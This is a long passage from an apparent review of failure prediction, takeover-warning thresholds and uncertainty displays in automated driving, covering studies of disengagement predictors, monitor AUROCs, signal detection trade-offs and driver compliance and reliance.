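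Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether unfamiliarity predicts failures in two networks. The first maps lanes from camera pictures, and an average error of more than half a metre in its lines counted as a failure. Unfamiliarity predicted these failures moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The second, VAD, is an end-to-end network that uses camera pictures to plan a path for the next three seconds. Its path counted as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average from the one a human drove, or hit someone the human avoided. For VAD the AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing.

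A plausible reason is that unfamiliarity is not the same as difficulty. A detector of this kind gives a false alarm on an empty road beside an odd-looking building, which is unfamiliar but easy, and misses a crowded junction, which is hard but familiar.

The idea may be more useful for classifying failures after they happen. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving system from its own disengagements, generates 1,000 possible continuations of each nearby road user's behaviour. It then flags behaviour that the model rated as extremely unlikely, such as a pedestrian speeding up after seeming about to give way. *DRARL* reports that it classified 92.5% of 2,400 frames correctly in one test and 94.7% of 600 in another. The disengagements had already happened, so these figures don't measure how well the method would warn of one in advance.

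### Predictors trained on past failures

If a network's own confidence is a poor guide, engineers can record where it goes wrong and train a second network to recognise similar situations. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, gave an early demonstration with about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland, which they divided into three equal parts:

1. They trained a driving network on the first part to predict a human driver's speed and steering.
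2. They ran it on the second part and marked a failure wherever its answer differed too much from the human's. They then trained a second network to predict any failure in the next two seconds.
3. They tested both networks on the third part.

The study assumed that a human would drive a fixed share of the time, and compared handing over when the predictor forecast a failure with handing over at regular intervals. When the human drove a quarter of the time, using the predictor improved safety by 154% over regular intervals, with failure defined as an error of more than 10° or 5 km/h. With a stricter definition of 5° or 2 km/h, the gain was 19%. The predictor also did better than an uncertainty estimate obtained by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The study did not report hit and false alarm rates.

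A quarter of the driving is a lot to hand back. The definition of failure is also doubtful, because a network can differ from one human driver without being dangerous. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that their network often "failed" at junctions partly because it had no information about where the driver wanted to go. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018), a survey, objected that such scores depend heavily on the driving network used and give barely any insight into what makes a scene hazardous.

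Disengagements are a more direct record of trouble. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, where the car detects a problem and hands over control, from active ones, where the car detects nothing and the driver steps in. Active disengagements are especially valuable as training data because, by stepping in, the test driver in effect labels a problem the car missed.

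*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2020) used recordings of BMW test cars to predict disengagements from the car's motion, with more than 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2021) used the car's planned paths instead. A car approaching an obstacle may keep switching between plans to pass it on the left and on the right while still driving straight ahead, so the changing plans reveal the trouble before the car's motion does.

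Kuhn's thesis brings these methods together. It uses the ten seconds before each of about 2,500 disengagements on roads around Munich, and an equal number of uneventful stretches.

| What the predictor uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering, acceleration and rotation | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera pictures | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

The combined method predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15%. An earlier version in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (2022) did not use the planned paths and had a false alarm rate of 20%.

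Seven seconds of warning would be very useful to a driver, but these rates come from a test in which half the sequences ended in a disengagement. In real driving, nearly all sequences end without one. If the system made one judgement every ten seconds, a 15% false alarm rate would produce about 54 false alarms an hour.

The predictors may also have learned a simpler pattern than the system's limits. The cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the uneventful stretches, and the predictor that used the car's motion did worst when the car failed while driving fast or succeeded while driving slowly. It had apparently learned to associate slow driving with failure. This helps distinguish a busy junction from an open road, but is much less useful for identifying which busy junctions the car can't handle.

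Not every disengagement is a near miss. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study of test reports that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Cautious test drivers take over early, as they should, so a predictor trained on their decisions reflects their caution as well as the car's limits.

### Predicting takeovers by ordinary drivers

Newer studies use owners' cars on everyday trips. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 hours of driving by 150 people, including 1,793 takeovers from driver assistance. Most takeovers involved the same kind of assistance setup. The data include video of the road and the driver, the car's motion, radar readings and the type of road.

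The researchers separated two tasks that earlier work had often combined. In detection, the predictor could use pedal and steering inputs, so it could detect that a driver had already begun to brake. In anticipation, it had no access to the driver's inputs, and its data stopped at least a second before the driver acted. They scored both tasks by average precision, which is higher when a method ranks real takeovers above other cases. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of cases that are takeovers.

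| | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Best method | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Takeovers caught at one false alarm an hour | 28% | at most 2% |

Almost all the success came from detecting takeovers that had already begun. This could help a car hand over smoothly, but it comes too late to warn the driver. Longer recordings, video features and larger models barely improved the prediction of takeovers before they began.

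The driving software openpilot already predicts its own disengagements. On the few trips with predictions available, it scored 0.293 at detection, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for the researchers' own method, which had the advantage of pedal and steering wheel data. Vision-language models, which interpret pictures and answer in words, did poorly without special training. The best of twelve, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.202 at detection. It is well behind the newest models, so its score is weak evidence of what they could do.

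A vision-language model trained for this task seems to do better. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) adapted a small model so that every second it either stays silent, observes or alerts the driver. When it observes, it delays the warning and samples the video differently to gather more evidence. The researchers trained it on dashcam recordings of crashes and other hazards, then tested it on 221 takeovers from real cars with driver assistance. It gave an alert in the five seconds before 88.7% of them, compared with 74.2% for an earlier method.

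On the main set of dashcam recordings, however, only 19% of the seconds it marked for an alert needed one. A further step merges these marks into fewer warnings, so the driver would not hear one for every wrongly marked second.

The gap between 88.7% and 2% is smaller than it looks, partly because the figures cover different kinds of takeover. Experts had picked out the 221 takeovers as critical, whereas the owners in *BATON* took over for any reason, which could include wanting to turn off the road. A camera pointed at the road cannot reliably predict that. The 2% was also measured under a strict limit on false alarms. Together the results suggest that a system can often recognise visible danger a few seconds ahead, but cannot yet predict most takeovers without frequent false alarms.

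### Two systems that disagree

Another approach is to run a second driving system and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) applied this to first-generation Tesla Autopilot. The data covered 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars, with 6,500 disengagements.

Researchers trained a network to steer from video of the road. For each moment, they compared its steering angle with a Tesla's, added up the differences over one second and predicted a disengagement if the total passed a threshold. The method needed no access to Tesla's software and correctly predicted whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds 90.4% of the time, so its miss and false-alarm rates averaged about 10%. They also ran it live in a Tesla, with a screen that showed when the two systems disagreed.

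As with Kuhn's results, the test used equal numbers of disengagement and ordinary periods. The researchers also counted the second after each disengagement as part of the disengagement period. By then the driver may be turning the wheel, which would itself produce a difference between the measured steering angle and the network's. Some of the 90.4% may therefore come from detecting the takeover, as in *BATON*.

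Kuhn rebuilt the method and tested it on the BMW recordings, where its AUROC was only 0.578. This was a rival's version, trained on less data and tested on roads that included city junctions. At a junction, two systems can agree about the steering while one of them is about to pull out without a gap in the traffic. Even so, the large fall suggests that the original result depended heavily on the test conditions.

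These are the main results for the learned methods. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers defined failures and false alarms differently.

| Method | Data | How far ahead | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | 150,000 Swiss sequences | Up to 2 s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fridman and colleagues | 6,500 Tesla disengagements | Up to 5 s | About 90% | About 10% of periods |
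| Kuhn, all inputs | About 2,500 BMW disengagements | 7 s | Over 86% | Under 15% of sequences |
| *Observe Before You Alert* | 221 critical takeovers | Up to 5 s | 88.7% | 81% of alert seconds wrong, on other recordings |
| *BATON*, anticipation | 1,793 everyday takeovers | 1 s or more | At most 2% | One an hour |

### Does a separate monitor make the same mistakes?

The usual reply to the problem of confident error is that a separate monitor need not make the same mistakes as the driving network. Kuhn argues that a monitor trained on recorded failures learns that the car went wrong "regardless of how confident the inspected system was". If the two failed independently, and the driving network misread one scene in 1,000 while the monitor missed one misreading in ten, only one scene in 10,000 would be misread without a warning.

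Fridman and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary photographs, where the assumption can be checked. Two image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had to name the object in each of 50,000 pictures. ResNet was wrong 25.2% of the time and VGG 29.0%. Disagreement between them exposed 57.6% of ResNet's errors. In the other 42.4%, both networks gave the same wrong answer.

If the two networks' errors had been independent, VGG would have been wrong on about 29% of the pictures that ResNet got wrong. Disagreement would then have missed at most about 29% of the errors, and far fewer in practice, because with a thousand possible labels VGG would seldom have given the same wrong one. Disagreement actually missed 42.4%, which shows that the networks tended to get the same pictures wrong. They had been trained on the same pictures and had broadly similar designs, as two driving networks from one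 company might.

Monitors that learn from failures do much better on driving data. On the BMW recordings, Kuhn's best camera-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.635 for the ensemble and 0.578 for disagreement. But as Kuhn acknowledges, it was trained on thousands of examples of failure, while the other two methods were trained on none. So this comparison can't show whether the monitor did well because it was separate or because it was trained on failures.

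The 2026 tests by Advani and colleagues help to separate the two explanations. They trained several monitors on VAD's past failures and gave each one different information:

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The car's motion and the route command | 0.753 |
| The planned path and the route command | 0.815 |
| VAD's internal planning data | 0.844 |
| Motion, planned path and route command | 0.900 |
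| All of these | 0.890 |

A monitor outside the VAD network did at least as well as one with access to VAD's internal data, and adding that data brought no measurable benefit. But the monitor that relied only on the internal data still did far better than the unfamiliarity score, which was close to guessing. The successful monitors were all trained on known failures, and this seems to matter more than whether a monitor is separate from the network.

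This is encouraging for a maker, because a supplier or a regulator could build a useful monitor without seeing inside the driving software. However, the monitors were worse at predicting physical danger than at predicting that VAD would drive differently from a human. The AUROC fell to about 0.70 when failure was defined as a planned path that came within a metre of another road user. In sharp bends, the monitors also did little better than chance at predicting whether the car would head in the wrong direction. Their high overall score for that error came largely from distinguishing bends from straight roads, much as Kuhn's monitor had learned to distinguish slow driving from fast. All these tests used recordings, so the planned path never affected what happened next.

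A monitor trained on failures can only recognise kinds of situation that it has seen before, according to a press release from TUM (2021), the Munich university where Kuhn did his research. If a new kind of situation looks normal to the driving network but leads it into an error, the monitor would miss it too, because no such failure has been recorded. Fog can also make both fail at once if they share a camera, so a radar or a map would be a more independent check than a second network using the same images.

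### What the system and the driver each detect better

The driver is in some ways the most independent monitor available, with different eyes from the car's and a lifetime of different experience. The experiments on drivers and on software mostly tested them separately, but they point to a fairly clear division:

| Limit | System | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| End of the motorway or mapped area | Better, with up to a minute's notice or more | Has to know the limit and remember it |
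| Missing lane lines | Better, because it can measure them all the time | 10 of 19 informed drivers left the system on |
| Blocked or blinded sensor | Better, if engineers built in a check | Cannot see the sensor's data |
| Thick fog ahead | Usually detects it on arrival | Better: 17 of 19 took over |
| Busy junction like earlier trouble spots | Fair, with many false alarms | Sees the traffic but not whether the car can cope |
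| Scene that the software misreads | Worse, since confidence may stay high | Better, if watching and ready to act |
| Pedestrian hidden behind a bus | Poor, unless it allows for hidden people | Poor: 12 of 19 left the system on |

The figures for drivers come from the simulator study by Boelhouwer and colleagues, and owners on a long drive would probably do worse. The system is better at measuring things that a driver finds tedious to check, and boredom doesn't affect it, but the driver is better at understanding what a scene means.

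In *BATON*, drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers, so the systems were seldom the first to act. This figure doesn't measure how often the cars failed to recognise their limits, because many of the takeovers may have had nothing to do with a limit.

The best predictors also depend on drivers for their training data. When a test driver steps in, the car's mistake becomes a training example. If an owner has stopped watching and the car misreads a junction but gets through by luck, nobody takes over, and the recording is labelled a successful drive. A maker that relies on its customers' takeovers to find the system's limits will therefore learn least about the failures that drivers don't notice.

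## Setting the threshold for a takeover warning

Any method of self-assessment produces a score for how likely the car is to be near a system limit. The maker then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the car warns the driver. A low threshold produces frequent warnings, most of them wrong, while a high one means the car reaches more limits without warning the driver. The calculations below use illustrative numbers, not data from a real car.

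### From a score to a warning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people notice faint signals, treats a warning as the result of comparing a score with a threshold. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Car warns | Car stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| System limit | Hit | Miss |
| No system limit | False alarm | Correct silence |

The scores of ordinary situations and of situations beyond the system's limits can be pictured as two bell curves, with the second further to the right. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. For example, a messy junction that the car can manage may score higher than a quiet bend that it can't.

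If the maker lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the car also warns in every situation that scores between those values. Some of these situations are real limits, so the car misses fewer of them, but the rest are ordinary, so it gives more false alarms. With the same detector, the maker can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Better sensors or training data can reduce both, because the scores of real limits and ordinary situations then overlap less.

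Designers usually set the threshold low because they assume that missing a real danger is worse than giving a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 study of collision alerts for pilots. How low it should be depends on how much worse a miss is.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the car has reached a system limit, given its score. Let *C_miss* be the cost of staying silent at a limit and *C_false* the cost of a false alarm, and assume that hits and correct silences cost nothing. A warning is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_false*. The expected cost of silence is *p* × *C_miss*. Warning is cheaper when

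*p* × *C_miss* > (1 − *p*) × *C_false*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*).

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, that something is wrong. The car should therefore warn the driver even when it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong. A ratio of 1,000 is not extreme. If one miss in a hundred led to a crash costing €50,000, a miss would cost €500 on average, and the ratio would be 1,000 if a false alarm cost 50 cents.

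The harm of a missed warning relative to that of a false alarm probably differs between levels of automation. A Level 3 user who is writing an email is unlikely to notice a system limit without a warning, so a miss does more harm than at Level 2. A false alarm is also worse at Level 3, since it interrupts the email and may cause a hurried, unnecessary takeover.

The rule also requires *p* to be accurate at very small values, which is hard to check because engineers need many thousands of recorded moments to detect an error. If the scores are accurate, about ten of every 10,000 moments scored at 0.1% will be real limits. If engineers find 20, the true probability may be twice the score.

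### Why most warnings are wrong

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 situations exceed the system's limits, and a detector catches 95% of them but gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Over 10,000 situations, it will give about 9.5 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. If each situation lasts ten seconds, the driver gets a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes and meets a real limit about once in three hours.

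A driver would be right to doubt even a detector with a 95% hit rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about collision alarms in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that, even with a sensitive detector and a low false alarm rate, only a small share of alarms precede a real collision.

To make half the warnings right while still catching 95% of limits, the maker would need a better detector, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, ten times lower. The table shows what happens if the maker only moves the threshold, assuming both bell curves have the same width. It measures harm in units of one false alarm and counts a miss as 1,000.

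| False alarm rate | Limits missed | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 10.0 | 999 | 1% | 1,035 |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 9.8 | 236 | 4% | 471 |
| 1% | 5% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1,900 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 6.0 | 1 | 86% | 4,000 |

The second row follows the cost rule and has the lowest total cost, but 96% of its warnings are wrong and the driver hears one every seven minutes. The rule counts each false alarm as a small separate nuisance and leaves out the possibility that after fifty of them the driver stops responding, which would make later hits almost as bad as misses. The best threshold is therefore probably higher than the one the rule gives, by an amount that depends on how drivers behave. A milder signal for middling scores might also ease the trade-off.

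In a doctoral thesis, Kass reports that about half of the alarms from conventional forward collision systems in everyday driving were unnecessary. That means about half were necessary, which is much better than 9%, perhaps because these systems wait until a collision looks imminent, when the evidence is clearer. A takeover warning has to come earlier. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same conflict in collision warnings, where an earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary.

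The table also overstates how often the car would warn about scenes that the software misreads. It is based on the assumption that limits tend to have higher scores than ordinary driving, but at the roadworks the old white lines are crisp and the score may be as low as on an empty motorway. Scores for limits like that are distributed like those for ordinary driving, so the car would warn about one in a hundred of them with a 1% false alarm rate and about one in ten with a 10% rate. Lowering the threshold that far would cause ten times as many false alarms and still miss most of these limits.

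### The driver and the system together

The driver is a second detector, so what matters for safety is how many limits both of them miss. Suppose that the system misses 5% and an attentive driver, watching without any help, misses 10%. If their errors are independent and the driver always acts on a correct warning, together they miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

If an attentive driver misses 10% of difficult situations and the system independently misses 5%, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, a twentieth of what the driver would miss alone. But a driver who gets used to the warnings may watch less. If reliance on the system raises the driver's misses to 60%, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. This is six times the earlier figure, though still less than the 10% that an attentive driver would miss alone.

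The pair does worse than the attentive driver when 0.60 × *s* > 0.10, that is, when the system's miss rate *s* exceeds about 17%. If the maker cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector in the table misses 19% of limits, and the pair misses 11%. That threshold makes nearly half the warnings right, but in this example it could leave people less safe than having no warnings. A driver might rely less heavily on a system that misses a fifth of all limits, but only after noticing the misses.

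False alarms can also lead a driver who relies on the system to ignore correct warnings. If the driver ignores one correct warning in ten and doesn't notice the problem in any other way, the driver and system together miss another 9.5% of limits. That brings the total to 12.5%, again worse than the attentive driver alone.

The errors may not be independent either, because some conditions affect both detectors. Fog hides a stationary lorry from the camera and from the driver. Suppose that one limit in ten occurs in fog, with these miss rates:

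| | In fog | In clear weather | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 41% | 1% | 5% |
| Attentive driver | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Both | 22.6% | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The overall miss rates for the system and the driver are the same as before, but they both miss the same situation 2.3% of the time, more than four times the 0.5% expected if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog. A maker who tested the system and the driver separately and multiplied their miss rates would underestimate how often both fail.

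In other conditions their errors may overlap less than chance would predict. Mud on a radar, for example, doesn't affect the driver's eyes.

People also tend to use detection aids badly. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave participants a yes-or-no judgement on each trial, along with an estimate of its certainty. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient ways of combining the aid's judgements with their own, and much worse than that of pairs of people working together.

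### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people can respond to a warning system. Compliance means acting as if something is wrong when a warning sounds, and reliance means acting as if nothing is wrong when there is no warning.

Ideally, drivers' compliance with warnings would depend only on how often warnings are correct, and their reliance on the system when it gives no warning would depend only on how often the absence of a warning is correct. In the base-rate example, 9% of warnings are correct, while a system limit is present in only about one in 20,000 cases without a warning. A rational driver would therefore look before acting on a warning and would worry little when there was none.

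Real people mix the two up. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while checking a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make.

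| Aid | Failures the aid missed | Alarms that were right | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 0 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid, apparently because they checked the gauge after each alarm. They also detected failures less accurately. Their joystick control was worse than with the perfect aid even while their own aid was silent, although that aid never missed a failure. False alarms reduced reliance on the aid's silence as well as compliance with its alarms. Misses reduced only reliance. When the aid prone to misses gave an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid.

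Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lead people to conclude that an aid is generally unreliable, because people notice a false alarm at once but may never learn about a miss.

These conditions were very different from driving. Failures occurred in half the trials, and no carmaker would want to sell an aid that misses 80% of them. But the aid that was prone to false alarms was right in 56% of its alarms, much better than the 9% in the base-rate example, and it still did a lot of harm.

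Wickens and Colcombe came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that designers can justify a higher false alarm rate because misses are costly. They ran two experiments with student pilots, who also had a tracking task and an imperfect alert. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both, but its errors were evenly split between false alarms and misses in one experiment, while the other had four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they judged conflicts between aircraft more accurately and did better at tracking.

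The rate of false alarms may explain the difference. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the aid gave an alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, while the pilots' alert did so in just under half of the safe cases. A moderate number of false alarms may be better than more misses, and false alarms may do more harm than good only when there are very many. Neither experiment tested enough settings to show where that point lies.

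An aid also stops helping at all when its reliability falls below about 75%, according to a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, cited by Wickens and Colcombe. Below this level, people may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it. A carmaker can't simply adopt this figure, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right. By that measure, the detector in the base-rate example is 99% reliable, but a detector that never warned would be 99.9% reliable.

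### Unreliable warnings in driving experiments

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed people short dashcam videos and measured how quickly they spotted a hazard. In the first experiment, 46 young drivers watched videos that always contained a hazard. When warnings were in use, a beep sounded in 80% of trials, so the only errors were misses and poor timing. Beeps sped up responses at every timing tested, even a tenth of a second after the hazard began. A beep half a second before the hazard made responses about 0.4 seconds faster.

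In the second experiment, with 48 new participants, half of the videos contained no hazard. For one group 80% of the beeps were right, and for the other 50%. The beeps made no measurable difference to how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards. Participants in both groups seem to have learned to disregard them.

This is discouraging for a takeover warning that is right 9% of the time, but the participants were already watching the screen closely and found most hazards without help. A beep can be more useful to someone who is looking at a phone. The participants also heard at least 20 false alarms in one session. Song and Wolfe note that earlier simulator studies typically had eight or fewer, and that some of those studies found that unreliable warnings still helped.

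Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, found that misses did more harm than false alarms in an experiment with actual takeover requests. They put 60 people aged 20 to 30 through six simulated drives of 18 minutes, half of them with a search task on a tablet. Each drive contained 15 events, and the system responded correctly to 93%, 80% or 60% of them. Its errors on a given drive were either all misses or all false alarms.

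After the system missed an obstacle, drivers were about 0.41 seconds slower in their next takeover. After a false alarm they were 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could be due to chance. At the two lower levels of reliability, drivers trusted the system less when it missed obstacles than when it gave false alarms. That makes sense, because a miss leaves the driver heading for an obstacle, while a false alarm only interrupts the tablet task.

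The slower takeovers after a miss are harder to explain. If misses reduced only reliance, drivers should have watched the road more and reacted faster. Chen and Liu say that drivers who had met several errors remained sceptical of the system's alerts, so they may have checked for themselves before acting on the next one. That would mean misses also reduced compliance, which Dixon and colleagues did not find.

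The effect of an unneeded warning also depends on whether the driver can see a reason for it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two kinds of unneeded collision warning in a simulator. Some came at random, and others came in situations that the algorithm classed as hazardous but the driver did not, as might happen when a car ahead brakes lightly. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, but those with a visible cause increased both in later events.

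Of the 100 false alarms in the base-rate example, those beside cones or in heavy rain may do little harm, and may even show the driver which situations are difficult for the system. The harmful false alarms are those on an empty road. A maker could consider this difference when choosing between two detectors with the same false alarm rate.

### When a system that usually warns stays silent

Bainbridge's argument implies that dependable alarms give people less reason to keep watching. If so, drivers who are used to good warnings may not be watching when the system fails to recognise that it has reached a limit and gives no warning. Four of the 18 drivers interviewed in Phoenix already believed that their car would always warn them early.

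Experiments give some support to the idea that drivers watch less closely when warnings are dependable. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports a simulator study in which 48 people supervised automatic emergency braking that missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. Drivers were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure when the braking was less sensitive and so more likely to miss hazards. Song and Wolfe also cite a study in which drivers who had experienced false alarms were better prepared for a miss than drivers whose system had worked perfectly, because they had learned to ignore the system.

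Because students in the study by Dixon and colleagues knew that their aid often missed failures, they accepted its silence only 5% of the time when it missed one. But an aid that misses only one failure in a thousand would give its users almost no reason to check.

Drivers in Chen and Liu's study took over 0.65 seconds later on average when the system missed an obstacle than when it gave a warning. The gap was largest, at 1.57 seconds, for drivers doing the tablet task with the 93% reliable system. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres in that time. This pattern fits the argument, but each of those drives contained only one error. The tablet task probably also accounts for part of the delay, and a warned driver would react faster than an unwarned one even if neither relied on the system.

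A fairer comparison is with a driver who has no automation. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which people braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. The experiment shows that relying on automation can delay braking, but not how much of the delay comes from its warnings. The Swedish test-track drivers also waited for the car to act, even though it gave them no warning of the object.

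Silence probably becomes more dangerous as warnings become more dependable, but dependable warnings can still improve safety. In the joint example, a system that missed 1% of limits would be safer than an attentive driver alone, who misses 10%, even if the driver stopped watching altogether. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports that warnings improved safety in a Level 3 simulator with 72 participants. The worrying case is a system that warns often enough to win the driver's trust but still misses many limits, particularly the misread scenes that a lower threshold would hardly catch.

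Varying the threshold with the driver's attention is a better remedy than deliberately adding misses to keep drivers alert, since each miss risks a crash. In a project description, the US transport department's Volpe Center proposed delaying the collision alarm, or making it less intrusive, when the driver is paying attention to the car ahead.

The threshold could vary with the driver's attentiveness. Suppose that failing to warn a driver who notices nothing is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which sets the threshold at 0.1%. If an attentive driver misses only 10% of limits unaided, failing to warn is on average as bad as 100 false alarms, and the threshold rises to about 1%. For a driver who misses 60%, the average is 600 false alarms and the threshold is about 0.17%. The attentive driver would hear far fewer false alarms, and the inattentive one would still get an early warning.

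This works only if the car can tell the two apart. The drivers in Sweden who watched the object and waited for the car to brake would have counted as attentive, so under this scheme the car would have warned them later.

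## Showing uncertainty and asking for attention before a takeover

A takeover warning is either on or off, but it is based on a score that can take any value in between. Two designs use the intermediate scores. An uncertainty display continuously shows the driver how well the system is likely to cope, and a monitoring request asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover may be needed. Both designs divide the judgement between the system, which indicates when trouble is more likely, and the driver, who decides whether to act.

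Researchers have tested these designs mostly in simulated Level 3 cars. The same signals might also help Level 2 drivers, because attention fades on a long drive.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

The simplest display is a symbol that appears when the system is uncertain. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a cartoon face with an uncertain look, which appeared in unclear situations, such as when the car in front straddled two lanes. The participants were busy with other tasks and got no takeover request, so they had to decide for themselves whether to intervene. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision than those without it. They were also more aware that the system could fail, yet trusted it more.

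In 2013, Helldin and colleagues gave some drivers a display of seven bars that showed how well the car could cope. These drivers spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without the display, but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the automation less, and Helldin and colleagues argued that this lower trust was closer to what the system warranted.

One display raised trust and the other lowered it, and both teams counted their result as a success. Average trust is not a very useful measure here, because a good display should make trust fall where the system is weak and recover where it is strong.

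In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car for a 20-minute motorway drive at about 113 km/h, with a search task on a tablet. One group had a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to 90. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the car sent a takeover request, 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so the driver could not just swerve.

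| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Request to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, but the other two differences are unlikely to be. Drivers with the heartbeat reacted about as fast as the others and then handled the situation better, probably because they already knew what was around them. As the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's share hardly changed. The heartbeat group also answered questions about the surrounding traffic better when the researchers froze the simulation and blanked the screens.

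Kunze and colleagues asked drivers several times how much they trusted the car, as a percentage. Only the group with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as visibility fell. The other drivers trusted it about as much as before, although they could have seen the same fog by looking up. The display worked by getting people to look up from a tablet, so it did not have to reveal anything hidden. A simpler signal might have had the same effect.

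### Displays compared with plainer signals

In her University of Toronto thesis, *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) used a simulator to compare a continuous reliability display, a takeover request 6 seconds before a failure, and no display. Some failures had visible causes, and others had no outward sign. Both designs helped, but when the cause was visible, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request.

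Part of that advantage may come from extra notice, because the reading on a continuous display can start to fall well before a request would be made. The comparison also favoured the request, because Hopkins had programmed the failure and could give 6 seconds' warning of it even though it had no outward clue. A real system often could not give that warning.

The largest of these experiments is less encouraging about displays. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) showed 215 people short documentaries on a simulated head-up display, which places images in the driver's view of the road. The car did all the driving for about 14 minutes, through a city, along a highway and into the suburbs. One group saw only the films. A second group also saw bars beside the picture that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty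 rose. For a third group, when uncertainty was high, the soundtrack continued but the picture was replaced by a message to check the environment. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Time looking at the film area | Part of that time when uncertainty was low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
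| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

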